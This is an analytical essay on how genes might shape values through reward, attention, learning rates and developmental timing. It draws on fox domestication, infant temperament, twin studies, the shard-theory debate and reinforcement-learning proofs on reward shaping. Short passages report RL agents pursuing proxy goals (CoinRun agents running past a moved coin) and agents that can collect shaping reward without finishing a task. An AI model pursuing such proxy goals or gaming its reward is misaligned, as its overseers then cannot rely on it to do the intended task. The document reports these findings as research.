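Here S is how far the chosen parents are above the population's average. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males are about 2.1 standard deviations above average and the tamest 20% of females about 1.4. Averaging the two gives an S of about 1.7, so each generation should be tamer than the last by 0.35 × 1.7 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations. Ten generations at this rate would make the average fox tamer than almost any of the founders. In real populations the change slows as selection uses up the variation, but it doesn't require new mutations.

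### A later start to fear

Ordinary fox pups start to respond to sounds 16 days after birth and first show fear at six weeks. Trut reports that tame pups respond to sounds two days earlier and show fear only after nine weeks or more. An ordinary pup therefore has about 26 days when it can notice people and does not yet fear the unfamiliar, while a tame pup has at least 49. Kukekova and colleagues report a smaller difference, in which the sensitive period for socialisation lasts 60 days in tame foxes and less than 45 in unselected ones.

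Stress hormones may be part of the explanation, as they are in rat pups. In foxes these hormones rise sharply between two and four months of age. Trut's team found that both this rise and the fear appeared later in foxes whose selection for tameness was more advanced. But ordinary pups are already fearful at six weeks, so the main rise comes too late to start the fear, though a smaller, earlier rise might. *Motivational Factors Underlying Problem Solving* reports that in a test at 45 days, ordinary foxes had begun to explore less and act more fearfully as their stress hormones increased, while tame foxes had not.

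Suppose a person feeds and strokes two seven-week-old pups, one ordinary and one tame. The ordinary pup is already afraid and may learn little except to keep away, while the tame pup may become fond of the person. The food and stroking could be equally rewarding to both, so the foxes would be a good example of genes shaping values through timing rather than reward.

But timing can't be the whole explanation. Elite pups seek out people before they are a month old, when even ordinary pups are not yet fearful. People's company may therefore be more rewarding to tame pups from the start. Quintin Pope takes fox domestication as evidence that individuals inherit different reward circuitry. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring how hard tame and ordinary pups work to reach a person at four weeks, before either kind is afraid.

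### The foxes' Canadian ancestors

Belyaev's tame foxes were descended from animals that fur farmers in eastern Canada had bred since the late 1800s, as Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) point out in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. Some of these farm foxes were already friendly. A 1922 photograph shows a fox dealer holding one in his arms, and the same dealer supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Popular accounts nevertheless say that Belyaev turned wild foxes into something like dogs within ten generations. Belyaev knew his founders came from fur farms, but he added to the confusion by calling the unselected foxes "wild controls".

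Trut also wrote that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. But Kukekova and colleagues report that most farm foxes still reacted to people with fear and aggression after decades in captivity. Both accounts could be right, because a breeder needs only a few friendly animals to start with.

Lord and colleagues mainly challenge the "domestication syndrome", a set of traits such as floppy ears and white patches that supposedly accompany tameness. White patches already occurred on the Canadian farms. They are more common in the tame foxes than in unselected ones (12% against 1%), but in such small breeding populations this difference could arise by chance. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports, based on a small sample, that much of the change in the foxes' skulls also came before 1959. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*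 accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that the criteria for the syndrome are too strict.

This dispute matters less for temperament. Lord and colleagues accept that the tame foxes inherit differences in social development, including the timing of socialisation. Their point about chance could apply to that timing too, since there is only one tame line. But Trut's finding that fear comes later in more highly selected foxes makes chance less likely. Measurements from another laboratory would still help, because the age at which fear begins is hard to determine. *Dogs, but Not Wolves, Lose Their Sensitivity Toward Novelty With Age* gives a range of four to eight weeks for published estimates in wolves.

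Researchers have also started looking for the genes involved. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* compared the tame and aggressive fox lines at 48,294 points in the genome and found significant differences at 68. Three of these were in a region that earlier work had linked to behaviour. These differences narrow the search, but they don't show whether a gene delays fear, makes foxes more drawn to people or does something else.

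### Timid babies

Psychologists can't breed people for temperament, so they follow babies as they grow up. Jerome Kagan of Harvard University showed several hundred four-month-olds unfamiliar objects and played them unfamiliar sounds. About a fifth thrashed their limbs and cried, and these babies were more likely than the others to be timid with strangers in their second year.

Many timid toddlers outgrow their timidity, but some trace of it often remains. In 2003 Carl Schwartz, Kagan and their colleagues scanned the brains of 22 adults whom researchers had classified as timid or bold in their second year. The amygdala responded more strongly to unfamiliar faces in the adults who had been timid than in those who had been bold. In 2020 Alva Tang, Nathan Fox and their colleagues reported that children who were timid at 14 months tended to be more reserved at 26.

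Mary Rothbart, another psychologist, described temperament as a combination of how readily a child reacts and how well the child controls those reactions. In a small follow-up study by her group, parents rated children as more prone to guilt and shame at about age seven if the children had been more fearful in the laboratory as babies. So early fearfulness may influence what a child later cares about as well as how nervous the child is.

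In the 1990s, Grazyna Kochanska studied whether young children kept to their mothers' rules when they thought nobody was watching. Among fearful children, those whose mothers used gentle discipline had internalized the rules more. Among fearless children, gentle discipline made little difference, and a close relationship with the mother mattered more. These findings are correlations, and mothers pass on genes as well as rules, but the findings suggest that children with different temperaments can learn different values from the same upbringing.

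### Learning more from bad surprises

A fearful child may find a scolding more unpleasant than a fearless child does, which would be a difference in reward. Or both may find it equally unpleasant, but the fearful child may learn more from it. The second possibility requires separate learning rates for good and bad surprises.

Suppose that approaching an unfamiliar dog turns out well, with a reward of +1, 60% of the time, and badly, with a reward of −1, the other 40%. A child starts with an estimate V of 0 and updates it after each dog:

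after a good outcome: new V = V + a × (1 − V)

after a bad outcome: new V = V + b × (−1 − V)

Here a is the learning rate for outcomes that are better than expected and b is the rate for those that are worse. The estimate stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

0.6 × a × (1 − V) = 0.4 × b × (1 + V)

Solving for V gives

V = (0.6a − 0.4b) / (0.6a + 0.4b)

| Child | a | b | Where V settles |
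|---|---|---|---|
| Learns equally from both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Learns more from bad surprises | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.33 |

The first child's estimate matches the true average reward, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so he keeps approaching dogs. Each kind of outcome feels the same to the second child, but she comes to avoid dogs, so the children's values differ even in the same-reward comparison.

Unlike the gap in the stew example, this one doesn't close with more experience, because a bad outcome always lowers the second child's estimate more. In practice she would probably stop approaching dogs once her estimate fell below zero, like the animal that never tries the berry.

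The two children's estimates differ only when outcomes are mixed. If every dog were friendly, both estimates would rise to 1, and if every dog bit, both would fall to −1. This could help distinguish the two explanations of timidity. A child who finds bites more painful should end up with a worse opinion of a dog that always bites, while a child who only learns faster from bites should not.

### The search for genes

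In 2007 two small studies seemed to link single genes to how people learn from good and bad outcomes. Tilmann Klein and his colleagues tested 26 men and reported that those with a variant linked to fewer dopamine receptors were worse at learning from mistakes. Michael Frank and his colleagues linked three dopamine-related genes to different aspects of this learning. Later studies have not reliably repeated such results. Common variants usually have tiny effects on behaviour, so a study of 26 people could detect such an effect only if chance exaggerated it.

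Larger studies now search the whole genome without choosing a gene in advance. In 2019 Richard Karlsson Linnér and his colleagues used data from more than a million people who described how willing they were to take risks. They found 99 regions of the genome associated with the answers, but a score combining the effects of common variants across the genome predicted only about 1.6% of the variation in those answers. They found no sign that the genes earlier researchers had favoured, including those related to dopamine, were especially important.

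In 2018 Sandra Sanchez-Roige and her colleagues studied delay discounting, the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, in about 23,000 people. They estimated that common genetic variants account for 12% of the variation in it. A later study of about 135,000 people, by some of the same researchers, found more than ten regions of the genome associated with it.

Delay discounting seems to correspond to the discount factor γ, and willingness to take risks may depend partly on how much a person learns from bad surprises. But these studies used questionnaires, which don't measure either parameter directly. Someone might choose $50 today over $80 next month because she is impatient, has rent to pay or doubts the money will come, and genes could influence any of these.

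### Values in twins

Most estimates of the heritability of values come from twins. Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra similarity between identical twins should come from their genes:

heritability = 2 × (correlation in identical twins − correlation in fraternal twins)

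Suppose researchers ask twins how much they care about tradition, and the answers correlate at 0.40 in identical twins and 0.20 in fraternal twins. The heritability is then 0.40. Growing up in the same family seems to contribute nothing, because genes alone would produce both correlations. The other 0.60 of the variation comes from chance, measurement error and experiences the twins did not share.

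In 2020 the psychologists Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed twin studies of personal values, such as the importance people attach to tradition, achievement or helping others. Genetic differences contributed to these values, though estimates varied a good deal, and experiences that twins do not share generally mattered more than their shared upbringing.

A heritability of 0.40 for respect for tradition means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in it among people in one population, not that genes produce 40% of any one person's respect. Heritability leaves out anything those people have in common. Nearly everybody is born liking sweet tastes. If everyone liked them equally, the heritability of that liking would be zero, even if genes determined it completely. The same would be true of a reward function that all people shared.

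Heritability also changes with the environment. Suppose that in one country genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation in some value and everything else contributes 6, so heritability is 4 / 10 = 0.40. If a uniform school system then reduces the 6 to 1, heritability rises to 4 / 5 = 0.80, although nobody's genes have changed. *The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022) endorses the argument that researchers would learn more about genetic effects on behaviour if they measured culture more fully.

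Heritability also doesn't show how the genes act. People with pale skin burn easily, so a dislike of beach holidays could be heritable without any gene for it acting in the brain. A gene that brings on early puberty could affect a girl's values by changing who her friends are. Genetic differences in reward, attention or learning rate could each produce the same heritability of 0.40.

### Miller's objection to shard theory

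In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller used evidence of this kind to criticise shard theory, which holds that people learn most of their values with the help of simple inborn reward circuits. He called it a relatively "Blank Slate" theory, one that leaves too much to learning. His argument had four main parts:

1. Many human values are heritable, including food preferences, religiosity and political views (about 40%).
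2. Growing up in the same family has surprisingly little effect on many of them.
3. Heritability often rises with age. For intelligence it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and helpfulness in children shows a similar trend between the ages of two and seven. Miller thought shard theory implied the opposite, because genes would set up the reward circuits before birth and experience would then take over.
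4. Genetic differences affect wiring throughout the cortex, which shard theory describes as starting out largely random.

Steven Byrnes answered that he would expect heritability to rise. He imagined a girl whose inborn reward function would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who has never heard any. As she grows up, she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to come across them. The example shows how the timing could work, but it leaves the main link unexplained. Byrnes admitted that he did not know what sort of reward function would make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism.

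Byrnes replied that only the fine connections in the cortex start out random. He thinks genes lay down the large-scale wiring, which biases particular areas towards learning particular kinds of pattern. This answers Miller's fourth point, but it does so by giving wiring a part in what people learn.

Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values and doesn't predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. He guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He also saw no reason why everyone's reward circuits should be the same. This is a good answer to the objection that heritable values refute the theory, but it also means that heritability gives the theory little support.

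Alex Turner had already answered a similar objection using the example of mathematics. Mathematical skill is heritable, but he doubts that genes specify it directly, because our ancestors had little use for algebra. He suggested that people inherit better learning parameters in the parts of the brain that end up doing mathematics, or differences in how neurons there first connect. Biases could be heritable for similar reasons. Turner's suggestion makes shard theory easier to reconcile with twin studies, but it relies on learning parameters and wiring instead of reward.

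Miller's examples don't separate these channels. He cited an analysis of 476 heritability estimates for animal behaviour, which averaged 0.24 across many species, and he interpreted most of the traits as differences in reward. He took boldness, for instance, to reflect how rewarding an animal finds it to investigate predators, which is close to Pope's view. But a bold animal might equally be one that learns little from a fright.

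Rising heritability doesn't distinguish them either. In the example with the dogs, the two children's estimates differ by an average of 0.08 after the first dog and 0.53 once the estimates settle. If two other children both learned at a rate of 0.1 but got rewards of 1 and 0.5 from a friendly dog, their estimates would differ by 0.05 after the first dog and eventually by 0.5. In both cases the effect of a genetic difference is small at first and grows with experience, so its share of the variation can rise as children get older.

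## Whether the other channels can be rewritten as reward

Twin studies can't separate reward from the other channels, and a defender of the compact-reward proposal can answer most examples of another channel by adding something to the reward function, such as the animal's hormone levels, a kinship index for each companion or the speed of the calls it heard in the egg. What this achieves depends on which of three claims the defender is making:

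1. An animal with the new reward function would behave just as the real animal does.
2. The real animal's brain produces this reward signal and learns from it.
3. The new reward function takes no more genetic information to specify than the channel it replaces.

The compact-reward proposal is about how brains work and how short their instructions are, so it depends on the second and third claims. The claim about behaviour is much easier to satisfy and shows very little by itself.

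### A reward for doing whatever one does

Suppose an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether the observer could work out what she finds rewarding. They divide the person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy, π:

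p(R) = π

The observer knows only π, and one reward function always fits it:

R(s, a) = 1 if she would do a in situation s, and 0 otherwise

If her planner simply picks the action with the highest immediate reward, she will do exactly what she does in fact do. Other combinations fit just as well. Take the woman who cooks her grandmother's bland stew every winter:

- Perhaps cooking it has a reward of 1, and she picks the most rewarding action.
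- Perhaps nothing is rewarding to her, and her planner makes her cook it anyway.
- Perhaps cooking it has a reward of −1, and her planner always picks the worst action.

The last of these is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler descriptions doesn't rule it out. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. All three descriptions need little more than a record of what the woman does, and no correct description can be much shorter than that record. They also argue, less formally, that the description most people would accept, with sensible desires and ordinary human biases, is longer. Their result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has defined exactly what that means.

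Biologists are better placed than this observer because they can record from neurons, inject hormones and move receptors. But a reward function that fits an animal's behaviour is not, by itself, evidence that the animal has that reward function. A function that rewards whatever the animal does is also far too long to be useful here. To specify it, a genome would have to list what the adult would do in every situation, and the compact-reward proposal was meant to avoid such a list.

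### Extra reward and inborn estimates

In one case, a defender can rewrite wiring as reward without any such trick. Some animals may be born with an estimate of how good something will be, like the one the BeamRider network started with, and such an estimate can be equivalent to an extra reward.

Suppose a mouse can be in its nest, on a path or at a berry bush. Reaching the berries brings a reward of 1 and ends the trip, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. To encourage the mouse, we could add a reward of 0.45 each time it steps onto the path. But the mouse could keep collecting this reward by walking back and forth between the nest and the path. Doing so forever is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.37, while going straight to the berries is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.35, so the best policy is now to keep walking back and forth and never reach the berries.

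Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this kind of mistake. They give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it gets the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is 0.5 on the path and 0 at the nest and the berries, stepping onto the path still brings 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but leaving it in either direction now brings −0.5. A trip to the berries therefore brings an extra reward of 0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, and so does a walk to the path and back.

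*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general derivation. In the sum of the discounted extra rewards, each state's potential Φ is added once and subtracted once, except that the starting state's is only subtracted, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This amount is the same whatever the learner does, so the best policy does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless we know more about the environment.

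Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, proved that the extra reward has the same effect as a different set of starting estimates. The proof concerns Q-learning, a method in which the learner keeps an estimate Q for each action in each state:

new Q = Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − Q)

Compare two mice with an α of 0.2. The first gets the extra reward and starts with every estimate at 0. The second gets no extra reward but is born with an estimate of 0.5 for anything it might do on the path. Both walk from the nest to the berries twice.

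| | First mouse: nest to path | First mouse: path to berries | Second mouse: nest to path | Second mouse: path to berries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At birth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After one trip | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| After two trips | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

On its first trip, the first mouse gets 0.45 for reaching the path, so its estimate rises by 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. The second mouse gets nothing there, but it expects 0.5 from the path, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 a step earlier, so its estimate also rises by 0.09. Their estimates also change by the same amounts on every later step. After two trips, both mice rate going on to the berries 0.18 higher than going back to the nest (0.68 against 0.5 for the second mouse), so they make the same choices.

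The proof applies only when both learners have the same learning rate and the same experiences, and keep a separate estimate for every action in every state. They must also choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as most standard methods do.

When these conditions hold, calling Φ wiring or reward makes no practical difference, and specifying it takes the same amount of information either way. But this doesn't help the defender much, because if both mice explore enough, they end up with the same best policy they would have had without Φ. Channels that leave lasting differences even after unlimited experience, like the rat's readiness to link taste with illness, therefore can't be equivalent to this kind of shaping. The proof also doesn't cover an inborn dislike of one particular action, such as eating a certain berry, because Φ raises or lowers the value of every action in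 a state equally.

### Learners with limits

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. An animal's limits can break it quite easily.

Suppose the mouse can also nap in its nest for a reward of 0.05 per step. Napping forever is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 and going to the berries is worth 0.9, so a far-sighted mouse goes to the berries. A mouse that considers only the next reward keeps napping, because reaching the path brings no reward. The extra reward of 0.45 would get this mouse onto the path, where going on to the berries (1 − 0.5 = 0.5) is better than going back (−0.5). An inborn estimate of 0.5 for the path would not help, because the mouse ignores everything beyond its next step. The two therefore have different effects on a short-sighted mouse, and the extra reward changes its behaviour even though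 it cannot change the best policy.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, build a theory of where reward functions come from that allows for such limits. They distinguish reward from fitness, which corresponds to how well an animal reproduces. The best reward function for agent A is the one that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average of f(h), where h is the life of agent A as it learns from reward function r

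Here f is fitness, and the average is over the environments the agent is likely to meet. Agent A includes a particular learning method and its parameters, so the best reward function can differ between learners in the same environment. For example, only the short-sighted mouse needs to enjoy the path.

This also explains how evolution could make an activity rewarding even if it does not directly help an animal survive. Singh and colleagues mention hungry rats that would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats that cross electrified grids to explore. They think evolution made exploration rewarding in itself because exploring led to reproductive success often enough.

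The theory is a good argument for the compact-reward proposal, since evolution can use reward to make up for an animal's limits. But it also means that a reward function alone doesn't determine what an animal does. Even with ideal potentials, the speed of learning can depend on other parts of the learner. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested such potentials on a 25-by-25 grid and found that how quickly the learner benefited from them depended on its starting estimates.

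### What a reward function cannot express

A Markov reward function, which depends only on the agent's current state and action, cannot express some preferences. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever of the four it chooses. If the agent's state is just its position, no Markov reward makes all four ways of doing this better than every other way of moving.

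In a simpler version of the problem, a man wants meat at either lunch or dinner and fish at the other, and doesn't mind which comes first. For meat then fish to be a best choice, meat must be at least as rewarding as fish at lunch, and fish at least as rewarding as meat at dinner. For fish then meat to be a best choice too, both comparisons must also hold in reverse. So the two foods must be equally rewarding at each meal, and then the man would be just as happy to eat fish twice.

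The obvious solution is to include what he had for lunch in the state at dinner. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when such additions are necessary. They start with an agent's preferences among histories, or sequences of events. If these preferences obey four standard axioms of decision theory, the agent acts as if each history h had a score u(h), and the reward for an event is how much it changes the score:

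reward for the event = u(h followed by the event) − u(h)

This reward function may need to depend on the whole history, which Bowling and colleagues point out could be too much for an agent with limited memory. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. If we put the same event before two possible futures, the difference in how much the agent likes them may shrink but must not reverse. The man violates this axiom because he prefers fish after a lunch of meat and meat after a lunch of fish.

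Another possible solution is to use several numbers instead of one, perhaps with separate rewards for food and company. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that such rewards can pick out any set of acceptable policies, provided the policies involve no randomness. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra flexibility breaks at least one of their axioms.

The kinship index in the formula for sibling aversion avoids the memory problem by summarising years of childhood in one number, but some mechanism still has to compute that number.

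Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that suits both. This matters for genomes because genes have to supply a reward function before the animal has met its surroundings, so a reward that could imitate another channel in one place may fail in another. For example, when 40% of dogs turn out badly, the child who learned more from bad surprises would reach the same estimate with equal learning rates if a bad dog were worth −2.33 instead of −1. If only 20% of dogs turn out badly, the two estimates no longer match.

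These proofs are about which behaviour is best under a given reward, and Abel and colleagues explicitly leave out the effect of reward on learning. Even a reward function that expresses a preference perfectly may not lead an animal to acquire that preference.

### Two cues and one reward

Attention is harder to rewrite as reward. Take again the two children who eat lentil stew every Sunday, one watching the pot and the other the grandmother, who are always there together. A third child divides his attention equally, so he learns about each at half the speed. With a total learning rate of 0.2, their estimates after five Sundays are as follows:

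| Child | Estimate for the pot | Estimate for the grandmother |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the pot | 0.67 | 0 |
| Watches the grandmother | 0 | 0.67 |
| Watches both | 0.34 | 0.34 |

One weekend the pot is at a neighbour's house and the grandmother is in the park. The first child goes to see the pot and the second goes to see the grandmother, although the stew was equally rewarding to both.

If a defender tries to give the third child the second child's preference by changing only his reward function, the obvious change is to reward the grandmother's company instead of the stew. This makes no difference until he meets her without the pot. She was there every Sunday, so he would have received the same reward of 1 each time, and both his estimates would still be 0.34.

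The rule could instead reward him for looking at faces. He would then learn to watch his grandmother, and she would get most of the credit for the stew. This could work, but the rule would need a face detector, just as an inborn tendency to look at faces does. The defender has moved the detector from attention to reward without making the genetic instructions any shorter. The same is true of the rat's associations, which a reward function could copy only by treating tastes and lights differently.

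The two versions also describe different mechanisms. Newborns probably show an interest in faces too early to have learned this interest from reward, although reward might strengthen it later.

As with the rat's taste and light, the difference between the first two children would fade if they often encountered the pot and the grandmother separately.

Artificial agents have developed different goals in much the same way. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game called CoinRun, rewarding them for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. They also trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents tended to choose the gem, so they seem to have learned to seek the colour.

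Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek examined this preference in 2023 by training more than a thousand agents in a simplified maze. They found that agents could develop different preferences when only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, differed. This is close to the same-reward comparison, since the agents shared a reward function and training procedure. An inherited difference in starting connections could presumably have a similar effect, though a random seed is not a gene. As with the woman and her stew, the researchers inferred the agents' preferences from their behavior, but they could test each agent in thousands of new mazes.

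### Age and closed windows

Reward that depends on age or hormones handles some cases well. A male hamster's attraction to female scent needs only a rule that makes the scent rewarding when testosterone is high. A sensitive period that has closed is much harder to imitate with reward.

Let the learning rate depend on age:

new V = V + α(age) × (r − V)

When the window closes, α falls to 0 and V stops changing, however large the reward. If α must instead stay at 0.2 and only r can change, V stays the same only if r − V = 0, so the reward must equal what the animal already expects. A chick that expects 0.9 from its mother and 0 from a yellow block must get those rewards. A chick of the same age that imprinted on the block needs the opposite rewards.

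The rule "After day 3, give the chick whatever it expects" can't be faulted for length, but its only effect is to stop learning, so it is another description of a closed window. It also depends on both the chick's situation and its estimates, so it isn't a reward function in the usual sense. To learn what happens in a real chick, researchers have to find out whether the reward signal or the response to it changes with age.

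Extra reward can also come and go with age without changing the best policy. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, Devlin and Kudenko in 2012 extended the result about potentials to potentials that vary over time. The timing can still matter a lot to a learner that hasn't yet found the best policy. Park and colleagues trained agents to control robot arms and navigate three-dimensional scenes. Some got a reward only at the goal, while others also got extra reward, based on potentials, for approaching it. Agents that got the extra reward only later succeeded more often than those that had it throughout, never had it or had it only at first.

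Park and colleagues compare this with Edward Tolman's experiments on rats in mazes. Rats that had first explored a maze without food did better, once food appeared, than rats that had found food there from the start. Free exploration seems to have taught them the layout. So the timing of reward affected what the rats learned, even though they all ended up looking for the same food.

Evolution could also adjust the timetable itself. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated evolution to find reward functions that change during an agent's training:

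r(t) = task reward + 0.003 × [a(t) × agency + b(t) × novelty + c(t) × closeness]

Agency rewards any action that has a visible effect, novelty rewards visiting unfamiliar states, and closeness rewards being near the goal. The weights a, b and c vary over time, and each schedule of weights has just 15 numbers. The program tried 12 schedules per generation for up to 15 generations, training a new agent on each and keeping schedules that led to success at the task. The agents' learning rate stayed the same throughout.

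In one task, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a square. The best evolved schedule scored 0.744 on average, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. Each average comes from ten training runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In a second task, the best schedule scored 0.902 against 0.871, but two of the four evolutionary methods produced schedules that scored only 0.266.

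Two schedules designed by hand scored zero on both tasks. One kept the three weights equal, and the other emphasised agency first, then novelty and then closeness, an order based on human development. None of these extra rewards is a difference between potentials, so an agent may have earned more reward by collecting them than by finishing the task, like the mouse on the path. The evolved schedules always began by emphasising novelty.

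A timetable of 15 numbers is short enough to fit the compact-reward proposal. But Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba tested agents in only two small grid worlds and measured their success at the task, not what else they came to seek. A useful next experiment would let the learning rate evolve alongside the reward, which would show whether selection favours changes in one more than the other.

### Three ways to measure a channel's share

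Even if everyone agreed about which channels exist, they could still disagree about whether genes shape values *mainly* through reward. There are at least three ways to measure a channel's share:

- How much genetic information it takes to specify the channel.
- How much of the inherited variation in a value comes from differences in the channel.
- How much the value changes when someone alters the channel.

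These can rank the same channels differently. Suppose an animal's fondness for company is

L = r × p × d

where r is how rewarding company is, p is how much of its time the animal spends attending to others and d is how fully the sensitive period overlaps with the time it spends among them. In an invented population, r is 1 for everyone. Half the animals have a p of 0.4 and half 0.6, and independently of this, half have a d of 0.9 and half 1. All the differences are genetic, and the average L is 0.475.

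Suppose researchers run three experiments, each making one change to the whole population. The first makes company unrewarding (r = 0), the second removes the attention bias (p = 0.3), and the third delays the sensitive period (d = 0.2). The lengths in the table are also invented.

| Channel | Length of description | Share of inherited variation | Fall in average L when altered |
|---|---|---|---|
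| Reward | 2 kilobytes | 0% | 100% |
| Attention | 0.5 kilobytes | 93% | 40% |
| Timing | 0.1 kilobytes | 6% | 79% |

Reward has the longest description and the largest effect when researchers remove it, but it explains none of the variation because every animal has the same r. Attention explains nearly all the variation but has the smallest effect when altered. The last column adds up to more than 100% because L is a product, so removing any one factor can remove most of the result. The figures in that column also depend on how large a change the researchers make.

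Voles are a real example of such a disagreement. Extra vasopressin receptors made male meadow voles prefer their partners, but natural differences in receptor density explained little about which prairie voles bonded more readily. A channel can therefore strongly affect whether a species has a value while explaining very little of how individuals differ in it.

Some of the argument over shard theory comes from using different measures. Byrnes estimates how long the code for the hypothalamus would be, at a few thousand lines of pseudocode. Miller uses evidence from twins to estimate how much of the variation in people's values is genetic. Both could be right, since a short reward function is compatible with highly heritable values. We couldn't work out from either estimate how much values would change if we altered reward or attention.

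Length is probably the hardest of the three to apply to real animals. It depends on the language of the description, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that switching languages can change the length by an arbitrarily large constant. That change could easily outweigh the difference in length between two short rules. Channels can also share parts. If one face detector both directs a baby's gaze and makes faces pleasant to see, we could count its length under attention, under reward or half under each, and we have no biological reason to prefer any of these.
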